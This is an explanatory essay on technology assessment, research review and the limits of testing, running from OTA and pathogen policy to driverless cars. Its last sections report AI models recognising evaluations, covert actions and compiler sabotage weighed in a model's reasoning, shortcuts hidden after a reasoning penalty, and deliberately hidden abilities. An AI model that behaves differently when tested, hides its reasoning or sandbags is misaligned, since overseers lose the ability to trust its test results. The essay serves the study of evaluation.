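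An assessment that changes a decision often removes the chance to test its forecast. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, maintained that OTA had seen that missile defence technology would not work as claimed. But OTA's reports helped Democrats in Congress to scale back the programme, so nobody saw how the full system would have performed.

Influence is only a little easier to measure. The New Atlantis links a few OTA reports directly to laws on subjects including trucking, preventive health care and the polygraph. Congress also saved several hundred million dollars by using OTA's options for a new Social Security computer system. The political scientist Bruce Bimber found that the office seldom changed votes visibly and mostly helped committees frame issues. Most congressional staff surveyed said the reports were useful, which shows that they valued the work but not that it was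 correct.

### Assessments of AI in 2025 and 2026

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissions it, and its secretariat is part of AISI, as noted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers, but the experts kept full discretion over the content.

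The UN has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. Because the two assessments share a leading figure, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between wholly separate groups would be.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) restates Collingridge's dilemma as an "evidence dilemma" for governments dealing with AI. The panel finds that AI's abilities are improving faster than the means of managing its risks, and that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking.

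The panel's mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This lets 40 people from very different countries publish together, but readers cannot tell from the general disclaimer who doubts which finding. OTA instead presented competing options, which made disagreement easier to see. Neither the panel nor the International AI Safety Report recommends specific policies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's chairs argued such recommendations would politicise its evidence.

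National and regional bodies study narrower subjects. In April 2025 GAO assessed the environmental and human effects of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It found firm conclusions hard to reach, partly because developers did not disclose key technical information. One of the options it gave policymakers was to keep current policy. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned a study of generative AI and copyright, which was published in July 2025. The study found that an existing copyright exception for automated text analysis had not been designed for training such systems. The committee can press for a new law, but only the European Commission can formally propose one.

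All these assessments date quickly. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and its writers had issued an update by October. *Yoshua Bengio* (Transformer, 2026) quotes their explanation that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". Figures on use change almost as fast. In February, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) gave at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. Five months later, the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at more than a billion. The panel plans shorter papers on single subjects between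 its annual reports, which should help with facts that change within months.

The two international reports have so far led more clearly to meetings than to decisions. The February report informed a summit in India, which Bengio did not expect to produce treaties. The UN panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN dialogue on AI governance open to all 193 member states. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later meeting of policy experts, where several participants thought the Geneva dialogue constructive and others found it abstract and its next steps unclear. The dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in May 2027. The polygraph study took almost five years to affect law, so a few months is too short to judge either report by its legal effect.

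### Advice without power

The main objection to technology assessment is that advice alone changes little. Officials can ignore a report, quote the convenient parts, commission another, or close the office that wrote it, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The objection is stronger when a developer can act within weeks, because a legislature may act too late even if it accepts every finding.

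Defenders reply that binding rules depend on expertise that somebody has to assemble first. In 1832 Congress asked the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why steamboat boilers kept exploding. The institute reported in 1836, and Congress followed its advice in creating what became the first federal regulatory agency. The need is similar for AI. The United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A regulator in such a country would have legal powers but depend on the companies for information.

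This reply is convincing where decision-makers have the time and staff to use the advice. In Congress, that capacity has shrunk. The National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and it proposed a new office to help committees recruit science advisers. OTA had trouble getting members' attention even when there were more committee staff to read its work. It condensed its reports into one-page summaries, and a senator asked its director whether they could fit on an index card.

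## Review of research before it is carried out

A review committee can stop the work it examines, whereas technology assessment can only advise. In the United States, three kinds of review cover research in medicine and biology. Ethics boards protect the people who take part in studies. Biosafety committees protect laboratory staff and the public from accidents. Dual-use reviewers look at legitimate research that could do great harm if someone misused the results or a pathogen escaped. Much of this oversight depends on public money, above all from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), because the usual penalty for ignoring a committee is the loss of federal grants.

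| | Ethics board | Biosafety committee | Dual-use review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A federally supported study of living people or their identifiable data, or a trial of a drug or medical device | Work with engineered genetic material at an institution that receives NIH money for such work | Federally funded work that might make a biological agent more dangerous |
| Committee | At least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution | At least five members, two of them from outside the institution | A committee at the institution, then a federal panel |
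| Main criteria | Low and justified risk, informed consent, fair choice of participants | Containment and training that match the hazard | Since July 2026, whether the work belongs to a prohibited class |
| Powers | Approve, demand changes, refuse or suspend | Approve, set the containment level or refuse | The panel recommends and the funding agency decides |

### Ethics boards

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors misled the men about their illness and withheld penicillin even after it had become the standard treatment. The study ended only in 1972, after the Associated Press reported on it. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required review boards at institutions seeking federal money for research on people. The act also created a commission to work out the ethical principles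 for such research.

The *Belmont Report* (1979) set out three ethical principles for research on human subjects. Respect for persons means letting people decide, with adequate information, whether to take part, and protecting those who cannot decide for themselves. Beneficence means minimising harm and weighing the remaining risks against the expected benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks, and it rules out recruiting prisoners or poor patients merely because they are easy to reach.

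The Common Rule, a regulation that federal departments adopted together in 1991 and revised in 2017, turns these principles into a procedure. A researcher sends the board a plan and a consent form. Many surveys and interviews are exempt, a single experienced member can approve a study with minimal risk, and the full board votes on the rest. University officials cannot overrule a refusal. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and devices. These rules apply even when a company pays for the trial, because the company will need the agency's approval to sell the product.

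Under the Common Rule, institutional review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. If researchers wanted to test whether a chatbot can change people's political views, the board would examine how they treat the volunteers, but not what a political campaign might later do with the findings.

### Evidence on ethics boards

Review boards often disagree about the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes a low-risk study that went to the boards of 43 Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted it, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. The reviews took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and used about 4,680 hours of staff time. Only about five sites (12%) required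 changes to the study's substance or procedures. Most resubmissions concerned the wording of the consent form.

Local circumstances might explain some of this variation, but they are unlikely to explain why decisions ranged from exemption to refusal. Boards can also be too lenient. In 2009 GAO sent three boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel on patients. Two rejected the plan, and the third approved it.

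Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single review board. This saves time, but it doesn't make the board's judgement more accurate.

Nobody has good figures on how much harm review boards prevent. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards and found little evidence on whether they protect participants. The effect is hard to measure because prevented injuries leave no record, and a fair comparison would require letting similar studies go ahead without review. Abuses like the Tuskegee syphilis study appear to be rarer now, but this is hard to attribute to the boards alone because consent law, journal rules and public attitudes changed over the same period.

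### Biosafety committees and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an engineered microbe might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better.

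The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

NIH turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, and for some work they also required microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Committees at each institution checked compliance. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only local oversight.

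Officials could easily loosen these early controls as they learned more, much as Collingridge recommended. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the field was small and most of its researchers worked at public institutions or universities. Berg himself doubted in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar meeting would settle newer disputes, partly because so many scientists now have commercial ties. The organisers had also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the later committees were set up to deal with accidents.

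The current guidelines still cover only engineered genetic material, although some institutions ask their committees to review other hazards too. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them to natural pathogens and toxins, with less paperwork for low-risk work. The new policy would apply to such biomedical research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. According to an NIH comparison (2026), institutions would also have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still listed the draft as under consideration.

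### The dispute over bird flu

In late 2011 American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to examine two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. The papers described work in which researchers had altered it so that it could spread through the air between mammals.

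Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board first recommended publishing the papers without the details that could help someone misuse them. In March 2012 it considered revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

The board had no legal power over the papers, and the altered viruses already existed. Withholding details could have made misuse harder, but it could not have prevented a laboratory accident. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including the two teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, which they later extended to a year. Meanwhile, the government moved review earlier, to the point when an agency decides whether to fund a project.

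A policy of March 2012 required extra scrutiny of federally funded projects that combined any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with any of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. It would have caught the H5N1 projects. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs, added a stricter process for H5N1. Later rules kept its structure:

1. A trigger defines which research needs extra review.
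2. The project must satisfy a list of principles, for example that no safer method could answer the same question.
3. Reviewers above the funding agency examine the project. If they refuse, the agency cannot fund it. If they approve, the agency may still decline.

Epstein regards the principle he calls "No Blue Sky" as the most important. Under the 2013 rules, researchers could make a virus only if it might also arise in nature. Without this limit, they might create a threat that would otherwise never have existed, and their findings would be unlikely to help against a real outbreak.

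### The funding pause and its successor

In 2014, federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved deliberately enhanced pathogens, but they showed that even the government's leading laboratories have accidents. That October, the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

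One group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative assessment of the risks. Another group, which included the leaders of both H5N1 projects, replied that the work was essential and could be done safely, and that its benefits were too unpredictable for such an assessment.

The pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS adopted a new framework. It required review of any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Reviewers examined four projects in seven years. According to HHS, they accepted two with changes and rejected the enhancement work in the other two. NIH funded the remaining work in one of those two projects and did not fund the other project.

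Four is surprisingly low. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but it is also possible that most of this research escaped review. In 2023, GAO criticised the framework for allowing subjective and possibly inconsistent interpretations, according to *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

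Some researchers objected to the phrase "reasonably anticipated" because nobody can know the properties of a new pathogen before making it. Epstein answers that any review before an experiment has to rely on a forecast, since waiting for the result would defeat the purpose of the review. This answer is sound, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever decides whether a project needs review.

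That judgement became a public quarrel over NIH-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, China. NIH had decided that the 2017 framework did not apply. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had paid for "gain-of-function" research there, and Anthony Fauci, who directed its infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul used the term to mean research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it to mean research that required special review. Epstein concludes that NIH was within its rights, given how subjective the wording was.

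In May 2024 the White House merged the various rules into one policy. The policy defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that experts would expect the outcome to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood". It also extended review to pathogens causing moderate disease and ended the exemptions for vaccine work and disease surveillance. However, it dropped the No Blue Sky principle, which Epstein finds difficult to explain. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects.

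### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. NIH suspended the affected projects in June. According to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), there were 40 of them, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

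The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. The outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the policy no longer includes a list of pathogens, so the ban can apply to any biological agent.

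For work that might fall within the ban, review has four steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project is, or could be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it could be, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the researcher to analyse its risks and benefits. Together they write a plan to keep the project outside the prohibited class.
3. A single federal panel reviews the plan and sends the funding agency a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
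4. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

Researchers whose work unexpectedly enters the prohibited class must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. Such audits address a weakness of the 2017 framework, under which HHS had little assurance that agencies were referring every project they should.

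The new panel asks mainly whether a project belongs to a class that no agency may fund, whereas the 2017 reviewers asked whether its benefits justified creating a dangerous pathogen. The boundary of that class is uncertain, partly because the policy still allows benefits to be considered in defining it. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026) notes that researchers and NIH's own policy office reportedly had trouble applying the 2025 order's criteria consistently.

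Lipsitch said that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected more strongly. Its chief strategy officer argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

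Agencies had 120 days, according to one passage, or 180, according to another, to tell institutions how they would apply the policy. In mid-November, around the 120-day deadline, Harvard Medical School still listed the paused NIH projects as waiting for that guidance.

The evidence does not settle whether a ban is better than case-by-case review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that this research can be dangerous, but the eight experts interviewed split evenly on whether the research had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from the research. One expert blamed the research for the Covid-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the pandemic's origin remains disputed. As with ethics boards, nobody knows how much harm review has prevented.

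### Review of AI research

Most AI research falls outside all three kinds of review. Training a model on public text usually involves no human subjects in the legal sense, and it involves no pathogens. Even the July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational biology, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern takes part. The policy does apply when researchers plan to make a designed agent in the laboratory.

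AI researchers have experimented with reviews of their own. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every submitted paper to discuss its broader impact, including possible harm to society. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and the organisers could reject papers over them. About 9% of the 9,467 submissions did not include this discussion. The organisers rejected four papers on ethical grounds and accepted seven others on condition that the authors dealt with the concerns.

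Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) studied 300 of the statements and found they varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Writing a statement may have made some authors think about consequences, but their research was already finished. Like the board that examined the H5N1 papers, the conference could influence only publication.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors had to state whether they had discussed negative effects on society and whether they had described safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Answering "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection, but organisers could reject a paper that lacked the checklist. Specialist reviewers still examined papers that others had flagged.

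Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier and must be complete before a project receives its funding. It began in 2020 with a grant programme at the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty members from several disciplines comments and can ask for changes. The panel considers the long-range effects that an ethics board has to leave aside.

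The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who ran the scheme, surveyed the researchers in *Ethics and Society Review*. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be between 37% and 77%. The respondents were also judging a process that controlled their funding, and the survey could not show whether the changes would prevent harm. Stanford has since extended the review to other grant programmes, but the review has no power over companies that pay for their own research.

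### Reviewing a training run like a hazardous experiment

Some writers propose that a government review the largest AI training runs before they begin. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a legal scheme in which a developer would need permission to train a model, and again to publish its weights or offer it as a service. They base the scheme partly on nuclear licensing, which requires permits both to build a reactor and to operate it. They use it to study what American courts would allow, and do not argue that it should take priority over other policies.

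The case for such a review rests on three premises. One of them, that a model can be dangerous before release, is well founded. Once a model exists, a thief could copy its weights, and the developer's staff may use it for months before any customer does. In some training, the model also takes actions with software tools, so a containment mistake could matter during the run itself. A review at release would come too late for these hazards, just as the 2011 review came after researchers had made the altered H5N1 viruses.

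Another premise is that reviewers can identify a training run as a distinct event. The largest runs occupy huge numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, so they are hard to start by accident. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes, or will pass, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although they do not need permission to continue. Like the 2012 list of pathogens, such a threshold is easy to apply, but it may miss a dangerous project that uses less computing power and catch a harmless one that uses more.

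The third premise, that reviewers can predict what a run will produce, is the weakest. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described using much smaller models to accurately forecast GPT-4's average error in predicting text. It also acknowledged that some specific abilities remained hard to predict. Reviewers care far more about those abilities, such as finding flaws in software that runs a power grid, than about average error.

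Epstein's defence of forecasting applies only in part to general-purpose models. Biologists who propose to alter a virus usually know which property they are trying to change, so a reviewer can consider that property. The developer of a general-purpose model hopes to improve almost everything it can do. Experts could find a "non-trivial likelihood" of many dangerous abilities in every large training run, in which case the test would no longer separate risky runs from the rest.

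Reviewers would depend less on forecasts if they set conditions that apply during the work. NIH's Wuhan grant required the researchers to stop and report if the altered viruses grew beyond a set limit. A regulator could likewise approve a training run in stages, with tests at each stage and a requirement to stop if the model showed a specified ability. But stopping rules depend on honest and prompt reporting. In 2024 HHS suspended funding for EcoHealth Alliance, the American organisation that held the grant, partly because it had failed to monitor and report on the Wuhan work adequately.

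Private funding is a more basic obstacle, because American rules on dual-use research have always worked through federal grants. Epstein points out that the executive branch cannot extend them to private work without authority from Congress. The July 2026 policy does not extend them either, although it requires federally funded institutions to report privately funded work of the same kind. The leading AI companies pay for their training runs with private money, so a similar condition on grants would miss nearly all the runs that matter. Mark and Scher agree that Congress would have to pass a new law, and warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. The 90-day target for reviewing a pathogen project would be a long delay for a developer that updates its models every few weeks.

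Risk also comes from the many small changes developers make after the main training run, when they train a model further, connect it to new tools and give it more computing time for each answer. Any of these changes can add abilities without another large run. The 2026 pathogen policy addresses a similar problem by requiring researchers to keep re-evaluating their work and to stop if its risk increases. An AI law could impose the same duty, but a committee could not study every change in advance, so the developer or a regulator would have to test the altered model in most cases.

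## What a test can and cannot show

A committee reviewing a plan has to forecast what will happen, whereas a tester can observe the thing itself. How much that observation proves depends on four questions:

- **Does the test measure what matters?** A polygraph records bodily reactions, not lies.
- **Does it sample the conditions of use?** A car that brakes well on a dry track may slide on ice.
- **Can it find rare failures?** A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses will probably not appear in 100 trials.
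- **Does the product behave the same way when nobody is testing it?** A steel beam does, but software may not.

People often doubt whether AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, measure what matters. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had some of the best published scores when it appeared in October 2026. According to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, some Google employees doubted that the model was as good as its scores. They found its programming uneven, for example when it built websites. Other employees thought Google had caught up with its rivals. Staff opinions are weak evidence, but a gap between the model's scores and its usefulness in practice is plausible, because benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and much ordinary work has neither.

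### The rule of three

Suppose that testers try a product *n* times under realistic conditions and it never fails. The trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result:

1. If the chance of failure in one trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
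2. Find the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a test of *n* independent trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

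After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence. A service with a million uses a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot establish that. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials, yet it would occur about 100 times a day in that service.

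Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. For the same reason, drug trials with a few thousand patients can miss rare side effects.

### Flight software

Some systems must be more reliable than any practical amount of testing could demonstrate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every ten billion hours on average. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years, before they could expect to see a failure.

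The two NASA engineers also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

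The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also cannot confirm independence at the level that aircraft need. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

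This argument does not apply to all software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day, and testers can feed it ten a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. Flight-control software handles roughly ten or more inputs a second, so confidence in it has to come partly from reasoning about its design.

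### Driverless cars

Common harms are much easier to measure than rare ones. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three, which here means dividing three by the death rate per mile, gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

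That figure assumes no deaths. If driverless cars did cause deaths, but 20% fewer than human drivers, demonstrating the improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human injury rate.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At these rates, its cars were in about 180 injury crashes over a distance where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The difference is too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

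Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024. At that rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even a record of no deaths would barely be statistically significant, and a single death would remove the significance. Waymo does report 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, which is encouraging, but the relationship between serious injuries and deaths might be different for driverless cars.

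The comparison also depends on the conditions of use. Waymo's figures cover city streets and exclude freeways, and its cities get little snow. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo report that one driverless service in San Francisco began testing in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it did more of its driving in areas where the expected crash rate was over 30% above that average. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for location, but cannot adjust it for time of day with the available mileage data.

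Independent work supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. The institute's researchers had to remove minor incidents that a human driver would not have reported. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more crashes of all kinds than human drivers. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes in slower traffic are usually less severe, so road type may explain some of the difference in injuries.

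Waymo's total also combines miles from many versions of its software. Splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, so a good long-term record gives less assurance about a recent update. Nearly all of this evidence comes from carrying passengers on public roads. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that test driving could not establish safety before release, and they recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence arrives.

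### People who search for weaknesses

The rule of three works only if the trials resemble the uses that follow. Attackers break this assumption because they look for inputs that make a product fail. Suppose an AI service's safeguards fail for one wording in a million. Ordinary users will rarely come across such a wording. An attacker whose program tries 100,000 random wordings a day would find one in about ten days on average, and could then reuse and share it. The safeguards would fail almost every time for anyone with that wording, although the product had not changed.

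A weakness in an AI model also has wider effects than an ordinary fault, because every customer of the service may be using the same model. An attacker who finds a way to exploit the weakness may be able to use the same method against all of them.

Testers can attack the product themselves, which people in computer security call red-teaming. If they succeed, they have proved that a weakness exists, but if they fail, they have shown only that they could not find one with the time, skill and access they had. They cannot calculate a failure rate from that result, because the next attacker may be more skilled or try something else.

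Developers can also prepare for a test if they know what is in it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors protect the criteria against gaming and choose their own measures, rather than only checking those the company selected.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In official laboratory tests, the diesel cars Volkswagen sold in the United States met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work, expecting to find that American diesels were clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, from a different manufacturer, generally met the limit. The report came out in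 May 2014.

Californian and federal regulators spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain its cars' high emissions. The company recalled cars for a software update, but further tests still found high emissions. It admitted the cause only after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. Its software recognised the official test and reduced the pollution controls at other times. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public in September 2015, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

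The laboratory test had measured the right pollutant accurately. Repeating it 1,000 times would have produced 1,000 passes, and the rule of three would have given a reassuring but false bound. Road measurement exposed the problem because the cars ran differently on ordinary journeys than they did in the test. It is less precise than laboratory work, since traffic, hills and weather vary from trip to trip, but emissions of 15 times the limit were too high for such variation to explain. The European Union began adding road measurements to its approval tests for new car types in 2017.

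### AI models that recognise tests

Engineers at Volkswagen had to write software that detected the test. An AI model can acquire a similar ability without anyone intending it, because its training data include many descriptions and examples of tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could distinguish text from tests and text from real use, using 1,000 samples. The best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

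A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, so researchers have to check whether recognising the test changes its behaviour. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that the increased awareness explained part of the improvement.

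Newer models have made test results harder to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model recognised tests much more often than its predecessors, and that evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results. He quotes the model's reasoning when it decided against sabotaging a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer. It wrote that it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model made the right choice, but an observer cannot tell whether it would have done so without expecting researchers to find out.

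One response is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This helps only while the writing reflects what the model does, and training can weaken that connection. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

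An overseer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure becomes a less reliable guide to what it was meant to track once people start to optimise it. Volkswagen did this on purpose and Google by accident, and in both cases one measure improved while something else got worse.

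### Tests that miss or outlast an ability

Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is if testers do too little *elicitation*, which means bringing out a model's abilities, for example by giving it better instructions, software tools or extra training. Differences in setup alone produced the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who had tried only the standard setup would have concluded that nearly a third of the benchmark was beyond the model.

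In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities and then tried to recover them. Careful instructions were enough to recover the abilities on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only further training revealed the abilities of the model in which they were best hidden. This is a particular concern for models whose weights are public, because users may have years to try such training, while an official tester may have only a few weeks and may lack the access needed to do it.

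A finding that a model "cannot" do something dangerous means that the testers did not get it to do so. The finding is stronger if they tried extra training and realistic tools than if they typed in a few questions. An overseer will find a report hard to use if it leaves out what the testers tried.

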